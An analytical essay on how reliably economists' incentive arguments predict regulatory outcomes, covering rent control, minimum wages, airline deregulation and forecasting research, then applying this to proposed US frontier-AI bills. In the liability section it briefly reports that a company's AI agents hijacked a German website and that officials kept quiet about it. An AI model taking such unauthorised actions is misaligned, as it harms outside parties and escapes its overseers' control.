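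Even when people can respond easily and immediately, the net effect may remain unknown. The gap in how employers treated Black and white applicants widened as soon as employers had to remove the question about criminal records from job applications, but researchers still disagree about whether young Black men lost jobs as a result.

A better explanation for which predictions got the direction right is whether the responses to a rule had opposing effects. Suppose one response should prevent 10 deaths and another should cause 8, and each estimate could be off by 3. The net effect then lies anywhere between 8 fewer deaths and 4 more, so even good estimates of both responses cannot establish whether deaths will rise or fall. The cases of concealed guns, hiring bans and minimum wages all involved opposing responses. A rent cap, by contrast, gave the owners of existing flats reasons to leave the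 market and almost none to stay. Similarly, every power station that found a cheaper way to cut pollution could profit from it.

Seat belts are an exception because regulators correctly predicted the direction of their effect, even though more careless driving would reduce the benefit. Laboratory tests had already shown that the belts gave a large amount of protection. Opposing responses make the direction hard to predict mainly when nobody has measured either of them.

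This explanation is easy to misuse, because after any failed prediction someone can think of an opposing response to explain it. It is more convincing when people published both sides in advance. Peltzman described riskier driving nine years before the first American belt law, and Holzer and colleagues warned about hiring bans in 2004, when few places had one.

When a market fit the model poorly, predictions of the direction of an effect suffered less than you might expect. State-regulated power companies did not minimise their costs as textbook firms do, but permits still made pollution cuts cheaper. The poor fit did more harm to predictions of size, and it led economists to miss some effects. Those who assumed that low-wage employers had no power over pay predicted too many job losses in Germany and did not expect quits to fall.

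Weak enforcement helps explain why so many predicted effects were too large. German workers got about half the pay rise the law required, and seat belt laws raised belt use twice as much where police could stop drivers just for not wearing a belt. Weak enforcement is not the whole explanation, because Seattle enforced its hiring law and people with criminal records were still no more likely to find work. It can also hide a law's harms, and may have done so in the early years of the GDPR.

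Evidence from a similar place did not guarantee a good forecast, because the evidence also has to match the rule and the period. German economists knew of the foreign research on minimum wages but argued that Germany was different. Forecasters in St Paul relied on San Francisco, whose law was much milder. Lott and Mustard studied the right law in the right country, but in years when crack cocaine distorted the comparison.

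### Airlines and other deregulated industries

Until the late 1970s the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, decided which airlines could fly between states and controlled their fares. It had no authority over flights within a single state, and airlines that flew only inside California or Texas charged much less for similar distances. Economists who predicted that competition would lower fares could therefore point to similar flights that the Board did not control.

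Alfred Kahn, an economist who had run the Board while it loosened its controls, later compared the results with only his own expectations in *Surprises of Airline Deregulation* (1988). He warned that he would be tempted to choose evidence that made him look prescient. Between 1976 and 1986, the average fare per mile fell 28.5 percent after inflation. Passenger numbers rose 87 percent and employment 39 percent, so each employee served about 35 percent more passengers. Price wars had pushed fares in 1986 so low that the industry lost money, but Kahn calculated that even fares at their 1985 level would have saved passengers $11 billion in 1986.

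These figures compare fares before and after deregulation, and fares were already falling before 1976 as planes improved, so we cannot attribute the whole 28.5 percent decline to deregulation. The prediction that fares would fall was correct, partly because lower fares within states had already shown that competition could reduce them.

Kahn admitted that he had not expected airlines to rebuild their routes around hubs, large airports where passengers change planes. He had thought that new airlines could always enter a market where fares were high, because large and small airlines seemed to have similar costs and planes are easy to move between routes. But by 1988 most of the new airlines were gone, and a few large companies dominated the main hubs. In 1979 he had predicted that with more competition "much of the price discrimination will tend to disappear", but airlines went on charging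 very different fares for the same flight. By his account, most advocates had probably not foreseen the congestion and delays either.

Some of his warnings came true, including his prediction that price-cutting airlines such as World and Capitol would fail if nobody limited the established airlines' ability to undercut them on selected routes. He defended the larger omission by arguing that if officials could not predict the best route network, they should not be choosing it. That is a reasonable argument for deregulation, but in making it he conceded that his forecast was incomplete.

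Opponents of deregulation had made an incentive argument of their own, that airlines would rush into the same markets and ruin one another. Kahn had scoffed at this but admitted that he was wrong, "at least temporarily". The industry's average profit margin fell from 1.3 percent in 1970–1977 to 0.1 percent in 1979–1986. The opponents were right about the rush, but up to 1988 it had not led to the harm they predicted, which was that airlines could no longer afford to expand and the public would suffer. Returns on all invested capital averaged 7.2 percent after deregulation, compared with 5.3 percent in 1970–1977, and airlines kept adding planes.

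Congress had also feared that small towns would lose their flights, so it created a subsidy to keep them. Kahn reported that no town with a guaranteed minimum of service had lost it, and he partly credited the subsidy. Clifford Winston, who also worked on the airbag study, cites his own research with Steven Morrison suggesting that the subsidy was unnecessary. It is hard to tell who is right because the subsidy began at the same time as deregulation.

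The US government deregulated several industries in this period. Winston (1998), in *U.S. Industry Adjustment to Economic Deregulation*, covers airlines, trucking, railways, banking and natural gas, and found that competition increased in all five. It increased even in markets that economists had thought were natural monopolies, where one firm can serve everyone at the lowest cost. Winston gives the example of Darius Gaskins, who had taught as a professor that two rival firms can often keep prices high, but learned otherwise when he ran a railway. Most of the studies Winston draws on compare costs and prices before and after deregulation, though he says that the few more rigorous ones found effects in the same direction.

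Five industries that moved the same way are better evidence than one, but they are not five independent tests, because the same economists used similar reasoning about each, in the same country and within about ten years.

Winston also points out that forecasters had generally used static models, as regulators did when estimating the cost of pollution rules. A model that assumes firms will not adapt overstates what a new rule will cost them and understates what they will gain when an old one is removed.

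### How well experts predict results

Researchers have tested forecasts more systematically by asking people to predict the results of experiments. Most of these predictions are about small interventions rather than laws, but there are far more of them than famous regulations.

DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, ran an online experiment in which nearly 10,000 people did a simple, tedious task under 18 different conditions, such as higher pay or a comparison with other workers. They showed 208 academic experts the results of three conditions and asked them to predict the other 15. The experts' average forecast was good. It had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was off by 5 percent of the average score, compared with 8 percent for a typical expert. It was more accurate than 96 percent of the experts.

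Researchers with more seniority, more citations or publications on the topic were no more accurate than others, and PhD students did at least as well as professors. Undergraduates, business students and online workers were worse at predicting the size of the effects, but as good at ranking the conditions from best to worst. This is consistent with the scorecard, where incentive arguments predicted the direction of effects better than their size.

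Averaging forecasts works because individual errors partly cancel, but an error that everyone makes does not cancel. The Chicago panel was nearly unanimous about rent control and seems to have been right about supply. German economists were also nearly unanimous about the minimum wage, but their forecasts of job losses were far too high.

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed a larger collection of 53,298 forecasts of 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, though the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. More confident forecasters were less accurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists also overestimate effects. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, forecasters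 were too optimistic about a programme that had no effect, and those who called themselves experts in the area were especially slow to accept evidence that it did not work.

One cause of this optimism is that people learn from published studies. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, studied "nudges", small changes such as a reminder or a simpler letter. In 26 published papers, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two government units, which kept records of every trial they ran, the average increase was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

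An earlier version of the study, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), also asked people to predict the government units' results. The median forecast was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure. People who designed nudges for a living were much closer, with a median of 1.95. They had probably seen many trials fail.

The most direct test of a priori reasoning is two tournaments in which social scientists forecast monthly changes in political polarisation, life satisfaction, racial bias and other measures of American society. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports that in the first, 86 teams received three years of data on 12 measures and forecast the next 12 months. On average the teams did no better than simple statistical rules, such as extending the past trend, or than 802 members of the public. In the second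 tournament, six months later, 120 teams did somewhat better.

About half the teams used only theory or intuition. They were not more accurate on any of the 12 measures than the teams that used data, and they were clearly less accurate on several. In the first tournament, the teams that used data beat the public, but the teams that used only theory or intuition did not. The tournaments began in May 2020, and forecasting trends during a pandemic differs from forecasting the effect of a rule. An economist can correctly predict that a minimum wage will eliminate 50,000 jobs without knowing how many jobs there will be next year.

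AI models now do well at this kind of prediction. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the published plans of economics studies whose results appeared after the models' training data ended. Across 862 results, the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a typical error of 0.053 standard deviations, a measure that puts different outcomes on a common scale. Using the average effect from the other papers as the forecast gave a typical error of 0.082. Five of the six models also estimated their uncertainty fairly accurately, with 80 percent ranges that contained the result 75 to 83 percent of the time.

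Of the 39 papers that Vivalt started from, 37 were randomised experiments. The other two studied bans on phones in schools and restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food benefits, and only these two resemble the regulations in the scorecard. An experiment usually changes conditions for a few people while the rest of the market stays as it was, whereas a law changes them for everyone, so rents rise in uncontrolled flats and airlines change their routes. The effects of laws are therefore harder to forecast, and forecasts of them should be less accurate than these studies suggest.

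### Ranges instead of single numbers

The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on poorly supported assumptions. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski 2011) starts from the point that conclusions depend on both data and assumptions. With the same data, an analyst can reach a stronger conclusion only by making stronger assumptions, which give readers less reason to believe it.

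Two analysts who make different strong assumptions can confidently contradict each other. In the 1990s, RAND estimated that cutting American cocaine use by 1 percent through action in the countries that produce it would cost an extra $783 million. The Institute for Defense Analyses, another research organisation, put the cost of intercepting drugs there at a few tens of millions. Politicians quoted whichever study suited them. An expert committee chaired by Manski reviewed both studies and concluded that neither was a sound basis for policy. The disputes over right-to-carry laws and minimum wages also depend on assumptions, although the data there are much better.

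One of Manski's examples is an incentive argument based on theory alone, with no data. In 1955 Milton Friedman proposed that governments give parents vouchers to spend at any approved school instead of running schools themselves. Friedman considered several reasons why public schools might be better, such as giving children common values, and dismissed them because it was not clear that they were valid. Manski objects that an advocate of public schools could equally have demanded proof from Friedman, and that theory alone could not settle the question because the answer depended on how large the effects were.

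He recommends reporting a low and a high figure. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of American bills, gives Congress a single number. In 2010 it predicted that a major health care law would cut the deficit by $138 billion over ten years, and a former director of the office replied that the law would raise it by $562 billion. Neither gave a margin of error. In Britain, departments that propose legislation must already state upper and lower bounds as well as a central estimate.

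Officials often reply that politicians cannot use a range. According to a story that Manski thinks may be invented, President Lyndon Johnson told an economist who offered one, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Manski answers that ordinary people make sensible probability estimates when researchers ask them to, and that there is no reason to expect less of politicians. He restated the case in 2019 in *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis*, where he still found exact predictions routine and expressions of uncertainty rare.

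The German minimum wage shows that a range is not enough by itself. Knabe, Schöb and Thum gave one, but it did not include the very small effects that most foreign studies had found, and the best estimates of lost jobs fell far below it. Allowing for any elasticity between 0 and −0.75 would have given a range from no lost jobs to about 900,000. A range that wide would have been of little use to legislators, but it would have shown them that the forecast depended almost entirely on a number that nobody had measured in Germany.

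Manski and the criminologist Daniel Nagin showed how to tell readers openly which assumptions a conclusion depends on, so they can decide which to believe. They studied whether confining young offenders in Utah made them more likely to offend again. With no assumptions about how judges choose sentences, the data supported only weak conclusions. If judges choose whichever sentence minimises reoffending, the data suggest that confining everyone would increase crime. If judges confine only the offenders they consider high-risk, the data suggest that confining everyone would reduce it.

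### What a plausible argument is worth

An argument is evidence for an effect only to the extent that people would be less likely to come up with it if the effect did not exist. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, expresses this as:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(argument available if the effect is real) / P(argument available if it is not)

Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that a rule will backfire, which is odds of 1 to 4, and someone gives you a plausible argument that it will. If such an argument would be available 90 percent of the time when the rule was going to backfire and 60 percent of the time when it was not, the odds rise by a factor of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, to 1.5 to 4. That is a probability of 3/11, or about 27 percent. The argument deserves some weight, but it raises your estimate by only about seven percentage points.

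These numbers are invented. The 0.6 matters most, and people tend to set it too low. Clever people can explain almost any outcome, as the memorandum on how absent fathers might avoid child support shows. If someone keeps looking for an argument against a rule until they find one, both probabilities are close to 1. Their ratio is then also close to 1, so the argument provides almost no evidence about the rule.

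An equally good argument for the opposite effect divides the odds by 1.5, which brings them back to 1 to 4. Someone who has heard both theories about the armed victim and the robber, and has only theory to go on, is left with roughly those odds for right-to-carry laws.

Data from a comparable case can move the odds much further. Suppose a similar rule has already backfired in a similar place, and that this would happen 80 percent of the time if the proposed rule were going to backfire and 20 percent of the time if it were not. That evidence multiplies the odds of backfiring by 4, from 3:8 to 12:8, which is a probability of 60 percent. Airfares within California and Texas gave advocates of deregulation this kind of evidence.

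The formula applies to the direction of an effect, not its size. It also assumes each new argument or fact is independent of the earlier ones, but ten economists who reason from the same model provide something closer to one argument than to ten.

### Which disputes leave a record

Counting how often plausible arguments in the scorecard turned out to be wrong would not give a reliable estimate of the 0.6, because the cases are not a fair sample of arguments.

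A rule becomes a famous dispute when both sides have a reasonable case, often because the rule prompts two responses with opposite effects. Opposing responses are therefore probably more common in the scorecard than among rules in general. They are a good reason to doubt a confident prediction about a disputed rule, but they may matter much less for the many rules nobody argues about.

Researchers also study outcomes that somebody already counts, such as murders recorded by police and jobs recorded by statistical offices. Nobody records how many apps were never written, or how much people value being left alone by advertisers. These gaps can favour either side of a debate about regulation. Studies of the GDPR measure firms' losses better than people's gains in privacy. Studies of right-to-carry laws measure crime, but not how much safer permit holders feel, which supporters of the laws would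 count as a benefit.

Selective publication can also distort the evidence. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that in the academic literature on nudges, researchers published a trial with no significant result only about one time in ten. Suppose the same were true of studies of regulation, and 100 teams studied a rule that has no effect. At the usual 5 percent significance level, about five would find an effect by chance. If all five published, along with a tenth of the other 95, about 15 studies would be in print, and a third of them would report a nonexistent effect.

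## How much weight incentive arguments deserve in debates about AI rules

By December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time. Under each bill, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee tests of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe how they differ:

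- The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.
- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

None of them is law, so people can only argue in advance about what they would do.

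### Why rules might make AI more dangerous

In 2023 a writer using the name 1a3orn described several ways this could happen in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*. One is that rules divert safety work:

1. Officials base their tests on the dangers people worry about when they write the rules.
2. The technology then changes faster than the tests do.
3. A developer cannot release a model until it passes, so managers put their safety staff to work on passing.
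4. Those staff would otherwise have studied more serious dangers.

In 1a3orn's story, a researcher wants to keep investigating a new model's unexplored abilities. The regulator objects that the model has trouble recognising people with features such as facial tattoos, and a manager orders the researcher to work only on that problem. The argument depends mostly on step 4, since a company could hire extra people for the paperwork and leave its researchers alone. 1a3orn cites the boards that review the ethics of research on human subjects as a precedent, but gives no figures.

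A related argument is that rules favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and already know the officials. 1a3orn expects useful open models to disappear if developers need a licence to train large models, leaving customers to buy from a few big firms. The economist John Cochrane argued similarly in a 2026 Cato Institute podcast that AI companies have reason to want rules that keep competitors out, because they have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on models that rivals may soon overtake.

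The GDPR hurt small firms more than large ones, which supports the argument that strict rules help large companies shut out rivals. But AI companies and their investors have not behaved as if they expect to gain from strict rules. A political fund set up to discourage AI regulation started with more than $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Anthropic circulated a bill that Hashim (2026) calls much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Large developers may still want some rules that suit them, but their lobbying looks more like an effort to keep rules light than to shut out rivals.

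The essay's third argument is that strict national rules push research abroad. In 1a3orn's story, the United States shuts down its AI labs, and within four years the research resumes in countries that care less about safety. 1a3orn did not think this exact outcome likely, and the 2026 bills are much milder than a shutdown. Developers cannot escape a rule that covers sales to Americans by moving their engineers, as Scott Wiener pointed out about SB 1047.

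One reader replied that aircraft manufacturing has some of the same bureaucratic faults, yet regulation probably makes flying safer. Listing the faults of regulation therefore doesn't show that it backfires. 1a3orn answered that people disagree far more about AI safety than about aircraft safety, so AI rules are more likely to enshrine a mistake.

*Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* uses an aviation example to argue the other side. It predicts that developers will pass off new models as slight improvements on old ones to avoid certification, and cites Boeing's 737 MAX, a redesign of an older aircraft. Two of these planes crashed, killing 346 people. The case shows that manufacturers can exploit a certification system, but the system may still save lives overall.

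The MONITOR Act would face the same problem, because any approval rule has to define what counts as a new model. The EU already has trouble with this. Under the AI Act, it is often unclear whether changing an existing model creates a new one, according to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026).

### Whether companies or governments look further ahead

*AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) argued that governments are badly placed to deal with catastrophic risks from AI. One commenter summarised the reasoning as politicians caring only about their own country and term of office, and objected that companies care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that companies take better account of future costs. A farmer about to retire, for example, will not exhaust the soil because that would lower the farm's sale price, but a politician about to leave office has no such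 asset to sell.

The farmer example works because the farmer owns the soil. The same farmer might let pesticide run into a river, since the damage to people downstream does not affect the price of the farm. Similarly, most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways, and says the question is whether we can rely on governments to improve them.

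Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, replied that supporters of regulation know it often goes wrong but think the world is in even more danger without it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo answered that supporters had written little about how industry influence over regulators could increase the danger. He also thought the strictest proposals had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe themselves, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI do what people intend. Ngo argued that if you think disaster is likely, your best hope is that you are wrong, and drastic action could ruin that hope. Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it.

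Neither argument can settle the dispute, which depends on the sizes of two risks that nobody has measured. The two sides are closer on policy than this exchange suggests. Kokotajlo also feared industry capture, left OpenAI partly for that reason, and opposes a general increase in regulation. Kokotajlo's minimum proposal is to require developers to report publicly what their internal systems can do.

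### Competition and liability

The main incentive argument for regulation is that competition makes developers neglect safety. Suppose two developers would each earn $10 billion if both spent three more months on testing, and $8 billion if neither did, because accidents would put customers off. If only one does the extra testing, it earns $5 billion and its faster rival earns $13 billion. Each earns more by skipping the extra testing whatever the other does, so both skip it and earn $8 billion. A rule requiring the extra testing would leave both better off.

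The conclusion depends on the payoffs. If customers avoided a careless developer, so that it earned only $9 billion when it was the only one to skip the tests, both developers might test without a rule.

The evidence that companies keep quiet about dangers is better than the evidence that they spend too little on safety. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes common legal advice to avoid putting dangers in writing, because opposing lawyers could use the documents in court. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials kept quiet for weeks after learning that the company's agents had hijacked a German website.

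Liability would make careless developers pay for accidents, but only up to what they can afford. Insurers are supposed to cover losses beyond that and charge careful developers less.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurance would reduce most AI risks, because it did little to reduce cyberattacks. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers lacked data on them. Attackers also changed their methods, and an unexpected surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many premiums. Insurers judged a customer's security from questionnaires that missed important technical details, so they mostly set premiums by revenue or industry.

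Suppose better safeguards would cost a developer $2 million a year and reduce its expected claims by $5 million. If the insurer could see the safeguards and lowered the premium by the same $5 million, the developer would gain $3 million by adopting them. If the premium depended only on revenue, the developer would lose $2 million. Insurers were also unsure which safeguards worked, partly because the lawyers they hired to oversee investigations sometimes did not want that information recorded.

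Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do better with risks such as crashes by self-driving cars, which are visible and frequent enough to produce good data. Their argument deserves more weight than one based on theory alone because it draws on a comparable market. But the largest AI developers may carry much of their own risk, in which case liability would affect them directly, whatever insurers do.

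The arguments so far have support for some of the four claims and assume the rest:

| Argument | What has some support | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rules divert safety staff | Existence, by analogy with research ethics boards | Direction, size and completeness |
| Rules favour large developers | Existence and direction, from the GDPR | Size, and that lawmakers will not exempt small firms |
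| Strict rules push research abroad | Existence, weakly, from investment after the GDPR | That the move makes AI less safe, size and completeness |
| Companies plan further ahead than politicians | Existence, for costs the company itself will bear | Direction, size and completeness for harm to outsiders |
| Competition makes developers neglect safety | Existence, weakly, from companies hiding dangers | Direction, size and completeness |
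| Liability makes developers careful | Existence, for frequent and visible accidents | Direction, size and completeness for rare disasters |

### Whether a pause would cause a jump

Some people who worry about AI also oppose a pause in its development, because they expect unused computing power to build up in the meantime. They call this a hardware overhang. The argument goes:

1. Governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for, say, five years and then lift the ban completely.
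2. Chips keep improving during the ban.
3. When it ends, developers can immediately train models with much more computing power than before.
4. Capabilities jump back to roughly where they would have been without the ban.
5. The jump is more dangerous than steady progress, because researchers and the public have less time to get used to each new level.

Step 4 follows less easily from steps 2 and 3 than it seems to. Suppose the computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing fourfold a year, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.4 and higher spending the rest. Over five years, that trend would multiply computing power by 4⁵ = 1,024. If spending stayed flat, better chips alone would multiply it by 1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4, or about 15 months of growth on the old trend. To catch up at once, developers would then have to increase their spending about 190-fold.

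The jump could be larger if developers were allowed to still sell their existing models, because they would keep buying chips. It could be smaller because AI is one of the main markets for advanced chips, so a ban would reduce the money available to improve them. If chips improved only 1.2-fold a year, the gain over five years would be about 2.5-fold.

Even if capabilities returned to the old trend as soon as the ban ended, they would not reach any level earlier than they would have without it. So the ban would backfire only if the sudden jump did more harm than five extra years of preparation did good. People who make the overhang argument often leave out this comparison.

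AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searches several hundred graphs of technological progress, taken from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries, for cases where an outside event interrupted a steady trend and rapid catching up followed. The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and there was little further progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and once cars began using them, the record rose very fast for two years. It did not quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again.

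The capacity of optical cables followed the expected pattern more closely, but the technology itself caused the delay, because engineers had to make three improvements at once before the next generation would work. Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, might have been a good test, but there is no comparable data on production costs before and after. People drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

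AI Impacts suggests several reasons why the pattern is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and when the experiments resumed, strict guidelines replaced the ban. A ban also drives away investors and skilled staff, who may be slow to return. AI Impacts concludes that an overhang is still plausible for AI but should not be the default expectation.

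Outside events rarely stop a technology while its main components keep improving, so the search had few chances to find a jump afterward. But the burden of proof is on people who predict a large one. Some build-up is plausible because chips would probably keep improving. Whether the effect on safety would be good or bad is unresolved, and the argument is incomplete because it leaves out how bans end.

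Irwin reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 to ban artificial superintelligence. The argument would apply most directly to that bill, but the jump would come only if Congress repealed the ban. The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth would let capabilities keep rising, so less would build up for a later jump.

In the discussion under Tabarrok's post, Matthew Barnett estimated how much a one-year pause would have to lower the risk of AI killing everyone to be worth it for people now alive. About 0.7 percent of people die each year, so if advanced AI would otherwise prevent those deaths, the pause would have to lower the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo accepted this test and guessed that a well-timed pause would lower the risk by at least 10 percentage points. Barnett thought the whole risk was not much more than 10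 percent, so a pause would have to eliminate nearly all of it to have that effect.

### How much evidence a rule should need

Many critics of AI regulation want lawmakers to wait for better evidence. Governor Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should not create new rules until they understand the risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before lawmakers adopt "highly committal" policy.

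Casper and colleagues reply that waiting for evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it, because companies control most of the information about their models and have legal and commercial reasons to keep it private. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition labeling requirement is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

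One list of 15 AI policy measures includes registering advanced models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks. By the same source's count, in February 2025 the EU had nine fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute that studies AI.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI to the tobacco industry's campaign to delay action on smoking. They point out that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to check the researchers' argument carefully, but they do not refute it. The two sides also agree more than they seem to, because the seventeen called for incident reporting and testing too, without specifying what regulators should do about them.

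The weaker part of the case for process rules is the assumption that they impose little burden and produce useful information. Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible next to the dangers of AI. But New York City's process rule on hiring algorithms produced few public audits because employers could decide for themselves whether it covered them. A reporting rule needs a clear definition of who must report, and a penalty larger than what they would lose by revealing bad news.

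Cochrane rejects the idea that better information would let regulators plan ahead. In an essay whose conclusion appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, he argues that if the consequences of AI are complex and unforeseen, the government cannot do anything about them in advance. According to the Hoover Institution's summary, he asks when experts have ever correctly predicted the social effects of a new technology. He would rather let people fix problems as they appear, as happened with aircraft.

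Cochrane's forecasts should face the same doubt. In the 2026 podcast he predicted that officials with the power to approve models would use that power for censorship, and his essay ends by saying that AI is "going to be great". He notes that China already restricts what its models can discuss, which gives the censorship prediction some support. But if, as he holds, nobody can foresee the effects of a technology, he has no better grounds for optimism than for alarm. His alternative also assumes that the first serious problems will be small enough to recover from.

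Winter and Bullock would avoid heavy rules for now but spend almost without limit on preparing governments to regulate, by collecting information, hiring experts and writing rules that officials can update. They point out that these preparations take years. They also think governments have a poor record of regulating technologies in advance. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

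Their best example is SB 1047's cutoff of $100 million in training costs. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying R1, one of the most capable systems at the time. The cutoff would have been out of date almost immediately, and changing it would have required a new law.

Like the other arguments, this one assumes the drawbacks are small. Winter and Bullock say that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months, which does sound like a small burden. They also say that regulatory systems are hard to change once established. If so, an agency set up to gather information may acquire more powers whether or not the evidence supports them. That risk might be worth taking, but it is another drawback of keeping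 options open.

Some members of Congress have proposed a rule of this kind for superintelligent AI. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Rep. George Whitesides's office, describes a plan to monitor how well advanced systems can do AI research on their own. The results would help test both sides' predictions.

### What is different about AI

The strictest AI rules would apply to far fewer firms than a minimum wage or the GDPR does. Representative Scott Franklin, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), said the original FRONTIER Act focused "only on the handful of companies" building the most advanced models. This narrow scope weakens the argument that compliance costs will crush small firms, as long as Congress keeps them exempt. It also weakens the case for overriding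 state laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing, but companies with billions of dollars in revenue can afford to comply with several laws.

Any prediction about how firms will behave is also less reliable when there are few of them, because one chief executive's decision to withhold a model or ignore a rule could determine the result. A regulator that deals with only a handful of companies may come to depend on them for expertise, which makes industry influence a more serious worry for an approval system like the MONITOR Act's.

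The possibility of irreversible harm weakens the argument for waiting. Hirschman thought governments could correct perverse effects because they make policy in small repeated steps, but they can do this only if they survive the first mistake. Suppose an approval rule would cost $50 billion a year and Congress would repeal it after three years if it proved unnecessary, for a total cost of $150 billion. If the rule were certain to prevent a $5 trillion disaster, it would be worth that cost whenever the chance of disaster was above 3 percent. If it would prevent only one disaster in five, the chance would have to be above 15 percent. If it would also cause some disasters, by diverting safety staff or pushing research abroad, and so prevent a net one in ten, the chance would have to be above 30 percent.

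A possible catastrophe therefore justifies acting on weaker evidence, but the rule's effect still matters. A rule that makes disaster more likely is a bad idea however large the disaster would be. Incentive arguments have been worst at predicting the size of effects, which this calculation depends on most. Some harms from regulation may also be hard to reverse, since governments often keep temporary rules, and delayed AI might have prevented a pandemic or a war had it arrived sooner, as Winter and Bullock point out.

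Rapid change in AI weakens arguments on both sides. It supports 1a3orn's claim that tests will go out of date, but it also makes it harder to wait for real-world evidence. Seven years after the GDPR took effect, researchers were still revising their estimates of how it affected investment. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people think AI could train a more powerful successor without human help by the summer of 2027. If they are right, most of those measures would come too late. The Act's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, so it depends less on forecasts of model capabilities.

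Incentive arguments have been bad at predicting whether a rule will help or hurt when the likely responses have opposite effects on safety, as they do for approval rules like the MONITOR Act's. Developers might test more carefully, or they might put their best researchers on paperwork and relabel new models as old ones. Before requiring approval, governments could measure its direct benefit, as laboratories did for seat belts. They could test models that developers consider ready for release and count how often they find a serious danger the developer missed. If they almost never found one, even modest side effects could make the rule reduce safety overall, but if they often did, the side effects would have to be much larger to outweigh the benefit.

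Liability rules like the SAFE AI Act's need a different test. Insurers already sell cover to technology companies, so researchers could check whether developers with better safeguards pay lower premiums. If those developers don't, Schwarcz and Wolff are probably right that insurance adds little, and the case for liability would depend on developers' fear of paying for accidents themselves.
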